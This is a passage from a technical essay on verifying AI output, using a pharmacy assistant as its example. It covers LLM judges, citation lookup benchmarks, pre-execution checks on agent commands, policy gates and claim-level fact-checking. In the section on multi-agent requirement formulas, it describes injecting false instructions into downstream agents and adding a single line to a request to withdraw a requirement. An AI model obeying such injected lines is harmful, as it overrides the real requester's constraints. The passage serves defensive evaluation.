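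The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the judge. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios in which caution conflicts with what the patient needs. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated omissions on a general scale, where zero meant the answer offered a workable way forward. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, also checked each answer against a physician's list of six to eight critical actions for that scenario. Gemini found no harmful omission in 477 of the 551 answers where Claude found one.

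Two physicians who used Gemini's scale agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better, so the scale itself seems to have been lenient. This doesn't show that Claude was right, because the physicians rated only seven of the answers Claude had scored. Claude also labelled 329 answers as covering every critical action, although its own item-by-item grades recorded a miss in 98 of them. A developer who uses a checklist should let ordinary software add up the item grades.

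A checklist also contains policy decisions. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no doctor who will prescribe more. Gringras counts it as an omission if the model doesn't give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but no guideline validates the ten-day schedule in his reference answer, and another physician could write the opposite rule. Evidence can show whether an answer contains a schedule, but somebody has to decide whether the checklist should require one.

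### Using past cases to help a judge

Where nobody has written a checklist, past cases can partly take its place. At Stanford's health system, a language model drafts replies to patients' messages for clinicians to edit. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge check 1,570 of these drafts for 59 types of error. The judge assessed each draft twice, once with only the patient's message and information from the medical record, and once with up to five similar past messages and the replies clinicians had sent, matched by physician, department and specialty, as well. A physician independently labelled 100 of the drafts.

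| | Without past cases | With past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts given exactly the physician's labels | 33% | 50% |
| Share of the physician's labels that the judge found | 29% | 58% |
| Share of the judge's labels that were correct | 23% | 44% |
| F1 score | 0.256 | 0.500 |
| Drafts flagged (the physician flagged 57) | 43 | 36 |

Past cases roughly doubled the judge's ability to identify the right errors, but its performance was still poor. The physician found nothing wrong with 43 of the 100 drafts, so a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 43% on the first row, better than the judge without past cases. Even if all 36 flags in the last row were right, the judge with past cases missed 21 of the 57 faulty drafts. All the labels came from one physician, so some of the disagreement may be a matter of opinion.

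Retrieval helped the judge here but didn't replace it. Old replies show what clinicians usually tell patients in similar situations, and so what a draft may be missing, but they don't prove that a dose is correct. If the clinicians habitually leave out a warning, the judge may learn that leaving it out is normal. The judge also often missed breaches of the clinic's own procedures, some of which are unwritten and known only to staff.

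Human review may have a similar blind spot. The judge counted fewer errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians had used than in the ones they discarded (0.27 against 0.69), but missed referrals to more urgent care and missing safety instructions were slightly more common in the used drafts. The gaps in these two error types were about one percentage point or less, and the used drafts contained only 36 errors of all types, so the gaps could easily be due to chance.

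### Misleading selections of true facts

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the evidence supports. For example, a news story may accurately report that a healthy young person died after a vaccination, and readers may conclude that the vaccine is dangerous even if such deaths are extremely rare.

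This kind of content can do more damage than outright falsehoods. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that unflagged Facebook content encouraging scepticism about COVID-19 vaccines had 46 times the impact of misinformation flagged by fact-checkers (Penn Engineering, *Reexamining Misinformation*). The unflagged content was less persuasive, but far more people saw it (MIT Sloan, *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook*, 2024). Because the ratio depends on how many people saw each kind of content on Facebook, there is no reason to expect the same ratio for a chatbot.

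Human fact-checkers look for missing context. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact rates claims "half true" if they are partly accurate but omit important details, as *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) describes. Software is at an earlier stage. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) proposes reconstructing the missing fact from other sources. The hard part is deciding which missing facts matter, since every text leaves something out. When *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to classify omissions, it found them in genuine news too, which left out complexity more often than misinformation did. If a developer can foresee a particular misleading omission, a specific rule is more reliable, such as requiring any answer that mentions a rare side effect to say how rare it is.

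### Advice that depends on the user, and predictions

Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for the person who asked. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a language model rated health and financial advice on a seven-point scale. For highly vulnerable users, the rating of the same advice fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the model was given their circumstances.

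Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied this scale to real conversations. For 5,657 of them, the judge could also see what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. With that information, it raised about a quarter of its low-risk ratings to high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, presumably because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can harm someone with an ulcer or a recent operation. Both studies relied on an LLM judge, and a list of someone's illnesses might make any judge more cautious, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is hard to dispute.

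A checker can verify some of this advice if the system has a record of the user. The pharmacy's database shows whether the customer takes a blood thinner, and a drug reference shows whether the painkiller interacts with it. By looking up both, the checker can catch an error that can't be seen in the answer alone. But the database won't show any medicines the customer bought elsewhere.

Predictions are different because the evidence doesn't exist yet. If the assistant says the customer's back will be better in a week, no source can confirm or refute it that day. But a source might report how many people with similar pain recover within a week, and the developer could require the assistant to quote that figure instead of making a promise. Someone can also measure the assistant's reliability by comparing its logged predictions with what happened later.

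### Severity and the evidence for a safety case

Errors of the same type can do very different amounts of harm. Clegg and colleagues give the example of a risk assessment before surgery that fails to mention a drug the patient took years ago. This would usually be harmless, but if the drug was bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, the high levels of oxygen used during anaesthesia can scar the patient's lungs, and many reported cases have been fatal.

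An average score can hide such an error. In a prototype that Clegg and colleagues built, one language model writes the risk assessment, others write their own as specialists, and a judge scores the agreement from 0 to 100. Critical risks count for 30% of the score, so an assessment that missed all of them but got full marks for everything else would receive 70, which the prototype classes as "medium". The prototype therefore caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person if even one critical item is missed. The pharmacy needs a similar rule, so that a missed drug interaction blocks an answer however good the rest of it is. The cap doesn't help if all the models overlook the bleomycin, because there is then no disagreement to detect.

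Hospitals and regulators may also want a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clegg and colleagues argue that an LLM judge's score is weak evidence for a safety case because nobody can trace how the judge arrived at it. In their prototype, the model's explanation described one part of the score as the number of matching risks divided by the total, but the prompt it had generated for the judge contained no such formula. They recommend explicit definitions, calculations in ordinary code, and a link from each verdict to the evidence behind it. They report no error rates, so their paper is more useful for deciding what to record than for estimating how often judges fail.

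An exact lookup meets this standard very well, because a log can record the identifier, the registry's response and the time. A check against retrieved text meets it less well. The log can record the passage, but a language model may still decide whether the passage supports the claim, and it might not treat "SpO₂" and "arterial oxygen saturation" as equivalent.

### The pharmacy's six statements

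| Statement | Source that could settle it | Suitable checker |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum daily dose | Current label for that product | Grounding check with a small entailment classifier |
| No interaction with the blood thinner | Drug-interaction database, or the labels of both drugs | Exact lookup of the pair, or an LLM that reads the labels |
| Journal citation with a DOI | DOI registry, then the article itself | Exact lookup for the DOI, then an entailment check of what the article says |
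| Helpline number | The helpline's own published number | Exact lookup |
| Recall last week | Notices from the manufacturer or regulator | Web search, with an LLM as verifier |
| No need to see a doctor | No single source; a pharmacist's list of warning signs covers part of it | LLM judge with the list, and a person for doubtful cases |

The dose and the interaction also depend on the customer. A label may set a lower maximum dose for older people or those with kidney disease, so the checker needs the customer's age and relevant medical conditions to apply the right limit.

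For the last statement, a checker can use the list of warning signs to establish whether the assistant asked about numbness, fever or a recent fall, and whether the customer mentioned any of them. If the customer reported numbness, a simple rule can forbid the assistant from telling him to stay at home. If he reported only that the pain was "a bit different this time", the list can't settle the question, and a judge or a pharmacist has to decide.

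## Checks by exact lookup in registries, documents and system records

An exact lookup can settle whether a pharmacy's helpline number is correct or whether a DOI exists. Using an LLM judge for these checks would only add a chance of error, so it makes sense to save models for questions that need interpretation.

| Question | What the software compares | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited article exist? | DOI, title, authors and year with a registry's record | The registry gives the year of print publication and the answer gives the online one |
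| Is the quotation genuine? | The quoted words with the text of the document | A line break in the document prevents a match |
| Is the source recent enough? | Its publication date with the allowed period | The record holds a year but no day or month |
| Has the publisher retracted the article? | The DOI with a list of retractions | The list is a few weeks behind |
| Is this the approved version of a document? | A short code computed from the file with the registered code | A harmless correction also changes the code |
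| May the AI agent take this action? | The proposed action with a written rule and the current records | The rule forbids more than the policy does |

An exact check always gives the same verdict for the same output and record. Its verdicts are also easy to trace. By contrast, *SoK* points out that automated fact-checkers generally don't record which document decided a verdict or what would have changed it.

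However, an exact rule can still miss most bad outputs. In one small simulation, a checker gave each citation 100 points and took some off for an old source, a dubious web domain or suspicious wording. In a run with about 48 valid citations and 52 fabricated ones, it rejected only 19 of the fabricated citations and none of the valid ones. Fabricated health claims often passed because they contained none of the conspicuous signs that the rules penalized. The checker never looked anything up in a registry, so we can't conclude much from this result about how well lookup works. But it shows why a rule-based checker, like a verifier, needs a third result, "unresolved", instead of treating every citation it doesn't reject as verified.

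### Looking up citations

Fabricated references now get past human reviewers. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found fabricated citations in 53. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well different checkers catch such references, using 2,526 bibliography entries. Of these, 1,036 are valid and nearly all the rest contain one of 14 types of error. The errors include DOIs that don't exist, real titles with another paper's authors, invented papers under real DOIs, and titles with one wrong word ("Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need"). The researchers made most of the bad entries by altering real ones or having a model invent them, and took 108 from real incidents.

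These are the results for some of the checkers on the development part of the benchmark, which has 1,119 entries, 54% of them bad:

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
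| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Lookup tool that compares all fields | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Lookup tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

DOI lookup alone does badly because most errors leave the DOI intact or involve no DOI. Only 46% of the valid entries have a DOI, so a checker can't treat a missing one as a sign of fabrication. The researchers also classified 72 fabricated citations from real papers. A fake DOI was the main fault in only 10, and 40 were realistic but entirely invented.

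One possible cause of the exact check's 4.3% false positive rate is that a publisher's website can block automated requests for an article with a valid DOI. The researchers' own lookup tool avoids this mistake by counting a DOI as missing only if the DOI registry rejects it.

The twelve models that judged from memory had false positive rates from 5.0% to 70.2%. The best of them caught about nine in ten bad references, which made them far more useful than DOI lookup. But if only 2% of references were bad, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, about nine in ten of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags would be false alarms.

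Models easily spotted placeholder authors such as "John Doe", but most had trouble detecting swapped authors and slightly wrong titles. Comparing an entry with its registry record can reveal both errors. GPT-5.1 caught 44.8% of the entries with swapped authors, while the lookup tool caught 98.5%.

The models' verdicts were also unstable. In May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 78.1% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the valid ones. In September, with the same prompt and settings, the figures were 91.6% and 16.1%. The researchers attribute the change to the service behind the model's name. A judge's error rates may therefore differ noticeably a few months after a company measures them. In a separate test, rewording the prompt changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

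### Why database searches can make a model worse

Access to a database lookup tool raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection of bad entries to 99.0%. But with the tool, the model also wrongly flagged 43.1% of the valid entries, more than three times its rate when working from memory in the same round of tests.

The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found nothing. That would make sense if every database held every paper, but none does. To isolate the effect, Kim and colleagues took the model out. They had ordinary software search three databases for each title and applied different rules to the same results:

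| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if at least two lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

These figures also show how patchy the databases are. For the average valid paper, the search failed in about one of the three databases. That average is the sum of the false positive rates (0.729 + 0.201 + 0.049), because a valid paper triggers the first rule if the software can't find it in one database, the first two if it can't find it in two, and all three if it can't find it in any.

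The strictest rule solves the problem of false alarms but misses three-quarters of the bad entries. If someone cites a real paper with the wrong authors, the databases do hold its title. So a good checker must also look for contradictions between the entry and the record. The researchers' lookup tool, bibtex-updater, works like this:

1. It checks that the DOI exists and that the publication year isn't in the future.
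2. It searches three databases for the title and first author.
3. It scores each record it finds as 0.7 × (similarity of the titles) + 0.3 × (overlap of the author lists), and keeps the best match.
4. It compares the DOI, title, authors, year and venue with that record, and flags contradictions.
5. If it can't confirm or refute the entry, it abstains.

The tool abstained on 14% of the entries, which count as passes in the table of checkers. On the others, it detected 99.2% of the bad entries at a 5.6% false positive rate. The tool uses no language model, but it is less exact than a DOI lookup because someone had to choose the weights and decide which differences matter. For example, its list of alternative names covers only 17 conferences and journals, and abbreviations of other journals caused many of its false alarms.

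A failed search can also be mistaken for one that found nothing. During the study, the database Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key. A checker that treats such an error as "no record found" will flag citations as fabricated whenever a server is down. Software should therefore record "no match" and "no response" as different results and count only the first as evidence.

### References newer than the model

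Models that judge from memory do worst on recent papers. Kim and colleagues tested the models on 300 valid papers from 2024 and 2025, many published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%, and eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 12.0% and 7.3%. They may be better at expressing uncertainty, or their training data may have included these papers.

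Each of the eleven models tested wrongly flagged between 94.8% and 100% of valid biomedical papers from 2026. In 89% of these false alarms, the model gave the date as its reason, for instance that 2026 was in the future. For biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, the date was the reason for only 2% of the false alarms. A program that compares the year with the computer's clock can't make this mistake.

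Reminding the models that their knowledge has a cutoff date helped, but mostly because they abstained more often. GPT-5.1 no longer wrongly flagged any of the recent papers it judged, but it abstained on 94% of the recent entries and 53% of the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained more selectively, on 49% of the recent entries and 9% of the older ones. Databases can also take weeks or months to add a new preprint, but a lookup that finds nothing today may succeed next month.

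### Lookup first, then a model

The best results in the study came from a cascade. The lookup tool checks every entry first, and only the entries it can't settle go to a model, which may make up to five searches for each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the cascade detected 99.0% of the bad entries at a 3.7% false positive rate. On a separate test set of 831 entries, it again detected 99.0%, at a 5.8% false positive rate.

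The detailed counts suggest that the model contributed little to the result. The first stage passed 498 of the 1,119 entries, flagged 384 and forwarded 237 to Claude. Claude flagged 151 of those, passed 2 and left 84 undecided, and the headline figures count the undecided ones as flagged. A checker that flagged all 237 without calling a model would therefore have given a different verdict on only two entries. An entry that the databases can't confirm is almost always bad in a benchmark like this one, where the papers are well indexed and more than half of the entries are bad.

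The model matters more where the databases are less helpful. On 152 valid biomedical papers, the lookup tool reached a verdict on only 29%, partly because its matching rules rely on the full author names and exact venue names usual in machine learning. Flagging everything it couldn't confirm would have wrongly flagged the other 71%. With Claude as the second stage, the cascade gave a verdict on all 152 and wrongly flagged 18.9%, while detecting 97.5% of the bad entries. These figures are probably a better guide than the headline ones for a pharmacy's assistant, which cites medical journals.

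Letting the model overrule the lookup can also make the check worse. When the researchers put the tool's findings into GPT-5.1's prompt and let it decide, it caught only 47.8% of the entries with swapped authors, barely more than it caught from memory and about half as many as the tool caught alone. It seems to have treated real mismatches as database errors. The cascade prevents this by giving the model only the entries that the lookup hasn't settled.

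The tool and the benchmark aren't independent, which is a serious caveat. Kim and colleagues developed them together, and some of the benchmark's categories mirror the tool's own checks. They therefore leave the tool out of their rankings and treat its results, including those of the cascade, as an upper bound. However, the tool had passed 40 of the 52 real papers that the researchers found they had wrongly labelled as fabricated, which suggests that it doesn't merely reproduce the benchmark's labels.

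The ranking also depends on what counts as a fabricated citation. In four of the error types, the citation refers to a real paper but gets details wrong, such as the conference. If flagging these citations counts as a false positive, the lookup tool does better alone than in the cascade. A wrong conference name is harmless to the pharmacy's customer, unlike an invented clinical trial.

### Checking commands and edits before they run

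An AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, can do harm through its actions as well as its writing. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested exact checks that run before an agent's action takes effect. One part of the study used 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, for 482 installed programs. The checker queried the computer to find out whether the program existed and whether the command was well formed. These two checks never rejected a valid command and caught half of the invalid ones. That share reflects the test's design, since it had equal numbers of four kinds of error and the checks detect two of them perfectly.

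The other two kinds were options that the program doesn't have. To catch them, the checker compared each option with a list taken from the program's help text. This raised detection to 95.8% but wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid commands. All 198 false alarms involved real options that were missing from the checker's list, the same mistake as assuming that something missing from a database is fabricated. When the checker abstained on the most ambiguous type of option, the false positive rate fell to 7.0% and detection stayed the same, but none of the planted errors were of that type, so the test could not have shown a loss.

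In the second part of the study, software applied 640 edits to program files that had sometimes changed since the agent read them. If an edit identified the lines to replace by number and the file had shifted by one line, the software overwrote the wrong lines 99.1% of the time without reporting an error. If the edit instead quoted the text to be replaced, and the software required an exact and unique match, it never changed the wrong place. When the quoted text no longer matched, the edit failed visibly and the agent could try again.

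The pharmacy could use the same idea. "Cancel the second prescription on the list" is dangerous if the list has changed, while an instruction that names the drug and the prescription number fails safely. Neither check establishes that the prescription should be cancelled. Althoubi's checks test only whether the software can carry out an action as written, so an agent that gives a valid drug name and prescription number for the wrong patient will pass.

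### Turning a written policy into rules

Some mistaken actions break a written company rule, such as "ask the customer to confirm before cancelling a booking." Developers usually put the policy in the agent's instructions and hope the agent complies. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate the policy into rules once, in advance, and then used ordinary software to check every action against them.

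The language model maps each sentence of the policy to conditions from a fixed list, such as "the ticket is basic economy". Ordinary software then tests whether each proposed rule can work at all. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate customers before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. The software repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 rules proposed for an airline's policy because they had structural defects of this sort.

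When the agent later proposes an action, a gate checks it against the surviving rules. The gate takes its facts only from database results and the customer's own messages, so the agent's claim that the customer has agreed doesn't count. If the gate blocks the action, it reports which rule the action broke, and the agent can try something else.

The researchers tested the gate on simulated customer service, with an agent built on an open model with 26 billion parameters. They measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules to avoid grading the gate by its own. Without the gate, 66.3% of the agent's changes to airline bookings broke the policy, compared with 2.6% of those the gate let through. For an online shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

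Part of the airline result depends on whether the policy is read as letting one "yes" from the customer cover several changes. If it is, the rate without the gate is 36.8% rather than 66.3%. The gated agent also made only a third as many changes to bookings. Inaction doesn't fully explain its safety, though, because the share of conversations in which it completed the task without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%.

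Yu and colleagues also compared the gate with an LLM judge that read the conversation before each change to a booking. The agent completed about the same share of its tasks with the gate (47.6%) as with the judge (47.2%). The judge needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations, and the gate needed none. The comparison measured task success, so it doesn't show which of the two stops more violations.

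A separate audit provides more evidence about accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 160 actions and disagreed with the handwritten rules on 77. In 30 of these cases, the records showed that the model was wrong. For example, it classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as past the 24-hour cancellation deadline. The rules were wrong in 3 cases. But 43 disagreements, more than half, were about how to interpret the policy, which a lookup cannot settle.

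The gate also blocked an action that the policy allowed. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers pay for a better cabin, and the compiled rule blocked both. The gate also can't enforce parts of a policy that weren't compiled into rules. Of the 40 violations it let through at the online shop, 21 broke two such parts.

### Code and a judge on the same decisions

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared exact checking with an LLM judge more directly, by having both check the same decisions. In their experiment, one agent reads a business request, such as an order to set up a payment schedule, and passes the requirements to other agents, which work out a decision. For each requirement, the first agent must supply a word-for-word quotation from the request and a formula that software can evaluate. The software discards any requirement whose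 quotation doesn't appear in the request, then tests the final decision against the remaining formulas.

The main test used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and fed false instructions to the later agents. In 61 cases, the later agents' first decision broke one of the original requirements. The software caught 78.7% of these cases, and the LLM judge caught 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attack, the software's false positive rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the judge's.

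It isn't clear whether this advantage extends to better models. Two somewhat larger models produced only 4 and 11 bad decisions in the same comparison. The software and the judge did equally well on the 4, and the software's lead on the 11 could easily be due to chance. With no attacker present, these models broke requirements slightly more often under the formula system than when they passed on the requirements as plain structured text. This happens because the software enforces whatever formula it receives, even one that the first agent got wrong.

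When Chen and colleagues supplied correct formulas themselves, Qwen3-8B's system carried out no bad decisions. So the remaining risk lay in translating the request into formulas, a step that still relied on a language model. An attacker can exploit this step by adding a single line to the original request, for instance to withdraw a requirement. This raised the share of runs that ended in a bad decision from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% for one of the larger models. Checking quotations did not prevent the attack, because the attacker's line was now part of the request and the agent could quote it accurately.

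An exact check can still enforce a wrong rule. The gate for airline bookings has this same weakness, and so would any pharmacy that had a model write its rules. Because the rules change rarely, a pharmacist can at least read them all before the system goes live, whereas nobody can read every verdict of an LLM judge. This kind of review isn't possible when a model writes new formulas for every request.

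### What a match proves

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant says the painkiller is safe with the blood thinner and cites a clinical trial. The DOI resolves, the title and authors match the registry, and the publisher hasn't retracted the article. These checks give the customer good reason to believe the trial exists, but not that it found what the assistant says. It may have excluded everyone on blood thinners, or found that they bled more often. *HALLMARK* tests only whether a reference correctly describes a real publication, so even a perfect score on it wouldn't establish that the trial supports the assistant's claim.

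A matching quotation proves that the words are in the document, but it can still mislead by leaving out context. For example, "we found no increase in bleeding" may come from a sentence that ends "in the first three days". Exact matching also rejects accurate paraphrases that the source fully supports.

To find out whether the trial supports the assistant's statement, a checker has to get the article and work out what its findings imply for someone taking this blood thinner. If the assistant had cited nothing, the checker would first have to find a relevant source.

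## Checking free text against the open web, step by step

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant tells the customer: "It doesn't interact with your blood thinner if you only take it for a day or two, so there's no need to worry." The sentence cites nothing, so a checker has to find the evidence itself. Call the drugs painkiller A and blood thinner B. If everything goes well, the check runs like this:

1. Split the answer into claims. This sentence contains two: "It doesn't interact with your blood thinner if you only take it for a day or two" and "There's no need to worry."
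2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. The first becomes "Painkiller A does not interact with blood thinner B if a person takes A for no more than two days."
3. Drop whatever evidence can't settle, in this case "There's no need to worry."
4. Write a search query, such as "painkiller A blood thinner B interaction short-term use".
5. Retrieve passages. One of them comes from the leaflet for painkiller A, which has a warning that regular use strengthens the effect of B but occasional doses do not.
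6. Decide whether the passages support the claim. Here they do.
7. Combine this verdict with the verdicts on the other claims, either into a score or into a decision to block the answer.

A language model usually does everything except the search itself and the final arithmetic. A mistake at any step carries over to later steps, and the final verdict rarely shows where the mistake began.

### Splitting the answer and rewriting the claims

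FActScore splits text into claims that are each meant to hold a single piece of information, and Min and colleagues got 26 to 41 claims from a typical short biography. Small claims make errors easy to locate, but splitting can cut off a condition. If the splitter keeps only "It doesn't interact with your blood thinner", the leaflet contradicts the claim and the checker blocks a correct answer. Passing a false answer is more dangerous. If the assistant had written that the drugs don't interact "even if you take it every day", and the splitter dropped those words, a page about occasional use could make the false statement look true.

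*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE's splitter had extracted from two models' answers to 14 prompts. They judged 12.68% of the claims incomplete. About half of these lacked a condition, and another 38% referred to something ambiguous. The splitter also lost an average of 1.24 links between statements per answer, such as cause and effect. Both halves of "A slows the breakdown of B, so you need less of B" could be true while the "so" is wrong, and a checker that tests only the halves will miss the error.

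VeriFact adds a repair step. Ordinary software looks for words in the answer that appear in none of the claims, and three language models then look for incomplete claims and missing links. If any of them flags a problem, a model rewrites the claim or adds a new one. A single model agreed only weakly with the annotators, but the three together found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing links. False alarms matter little here because rewriting a complete claim normally leaves it complete. VeriFact produced 19.2% fewer incomplete claims than the best competing method, and the repair cut missing links by 37%. The pharmacy could borrow just the word check, which needs no language model, and raise an alarm whenever an "if", "unless" or "only" in the answer is missing from the claims.

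Splitting a sentence too finely can also produce overlapping claims. From one sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the sentence is wrong, a score based on these claims counts some of the error more than once.

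Extracted claims can also contain pronouns. FActScore leaves them in, which works when every claim is about the same person. SAFE replaces them with a separate model call. Song and colleagues avoided that extra call in VeriScore by giving the extractor the user's question, followed by up to three sentences before the one it is working on, that sentence, and one sentence after it. None of these methods helps if the name is outside the text given to the model. The customer may have named his blood thinner ten messages earlier, or the name may be only in the pharmacy's records. The checker will then search for blood thinners in general and may find a page about a different one. This error is easy to spot in a log because the claim still contains "it", "your" or the name of a class of drugs.

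### Dropping what evidence cannot settle

FActScore and SAFE extract claims from every sentence, including those not worth checking. Song and colleagues found that SAFE produced claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". SAFE later removes irrelevant claims, but this step sometimes removed checkable ones too.

VeriScore extracts only checkable statements, so the number of claims varies with the kind of text, from 0.03 per sentence in short stories to 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books. Three raters compared its claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 ratings. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because the researchers skipped its relevance step to save time and money, and that step would have removed some irrelevant claims.

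For a safety check, the bigger risk is that the extractor drops too much. VeriScore ignores advice, and the most dangerous statements in a health answer are often phrased as advice. "You can take the two together" is a recommendation that relies on the same factual claim as "the two don't interact". An extractor built to measure factuality may skip it, leaving the later steps with nothing to refute. A pharmacy should therefore instruct the extractor to turn advice about drugs into the factual claim behind it. If an answer mentions two drugs but the extractor finds no claim about them, the checker should return "unresolved" rather than let the answer through.

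### Searching

VeriScore uses the claim as the query. This takes little compute, but a search for "painkiller A does not interact with blood thinner B" may favour pages that use those words, such as a forum post by someone who took both and felt fine. A neutral query about the interaction seems safer. SAFE has a model write up to five queries for each claim and runs a search after each one.

Queries also fail when they are too broad. A search to check whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 can return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and the 1922 ceremony, which a model can easily confuse. For the drug claim, a query that is too broad could return general pages about painkillers and bleeding that mention both drugs, but never in the same sentence.

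Reading beyond the first few search results is worthwhile. In Song and colleagues' study, annotators found that the top Google result helped to confirm or refute a claim 35.6% of the time. The figure was still between 27.0% and 29.2% for the sixth to ninth results, then fell to 13.3% for the tenth. But VeriScore uses only the title and short extract that Google displays, which is risky when an exception matters. The extract from the leaflet, for example, might end just before the part about occasional doses.

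The choice of source may matter less for some topics than for others. *FactAlign* (2024), a project on training models to be more factual, replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure. It reported a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions' counts of supported claims, and 0.82 between their counts of claims that were not supported. But the prompts asked about specific objects, such as people and places, which encyclopaedias cover best, so the result doesn't justify checking drug interactions against Wikipedia.

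### Deciding whether the evidence supports the claim

VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the search results support every part of it. For example, evidence that drug A does not interact with blood thinner B isn't enough to support a claim about both B and a second blood thinner. In principle the verifier can also return "contradicted" or "inconclusive", but Song and colleagues merged the two into "unsupported", partly because language models did worse with three options. Contradictions were also rare, since few web pages deny claims that a chatbot has just made up, and the annotators found only 9 among 320 claims.

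VeriScore marked as unsupported a claim that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. The researchers searched at length and found no evidence for or against it. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell this claim from one that was proven false.

The drug claim is also difficult to check because it is about something that does not happen. The best evidence that A does not interact with B is often a complete list of A's interactions that omits B. A verifier that sees only an extract can't check whether the list is complete. Min and colleagues found the reverse problem when they examined 30 unsupported claims by the search engine Perplexity. A single Wikipedia sentence was enough to contradict each of 13 claims, but for 7 others someone had to read a whole page and notice that something was absent, such as a film missing from an actress's list of credits.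 Because the verifier needs a complete list, looking up drug interactions in a maintained database is better than searching the web.

How well different models make the support decision is a large subject in itself. Even with a perfect verifier, the system would still need a way to combine thirty verdicts into one.

### FActScore and what its 2% error means

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to average them. If a source supports S of an answer's claims and fails to support N, the answer's FActScore is

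S / (S + N).

A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding prompts it declined to answer. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: there is no dispute about whether the source supports a claim, the source doesn't contradict itself, and every claim matters equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three. These assumptions suit biographies checked against Wikipedia reasonably well, but the third is plainly false for the pharmacy's answer, where the interaction matters far more than the name of a tablet's manufacturer.

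The human labels behind FActScore were fairly reliable. When two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which system had written them. The automated version became popular partly because its error was below 2%. That figure is the difference between the estimated and true average scores, and it holds only when the best estimator is used for each system. One estimator was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but 9.9 points off for Perplexity.

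An accurate average doesn't require accurate verdicts, either. That estimator used a small, 7-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT judged individual claims better, yet gave a worse estimate of the average for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, because most of its mistakes were passing claims that Wikipedia didn't support. The small model made mistakes in both directions, and they largely cancelled out. That is fine for ranking systems, but wrongly rejecting a true claim in one answer doesn't help a customer who reads a false claim in another.

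### SAFE and the reward for saying more

A model can get a high FActScore by saying very little. Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in 2024 with a score called F1@K, which they introduced together with SAFE. It combines the share of claims that the evidence supports, P, with a measure of how much the answer contains, R:

P = S / (S + N)

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

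K is the number of supported claims an answer needs to earn full marks for content. *FactAlign* set K to 100. At that value, an answer with six correct claims and no false ones scores 0.11, while an answer with 100 correct claims and 10 false ones scores 0.95. That might be reasonable for an encyclopaedia article, but it would be a bad way to grade replies to someone asking about a sore back.

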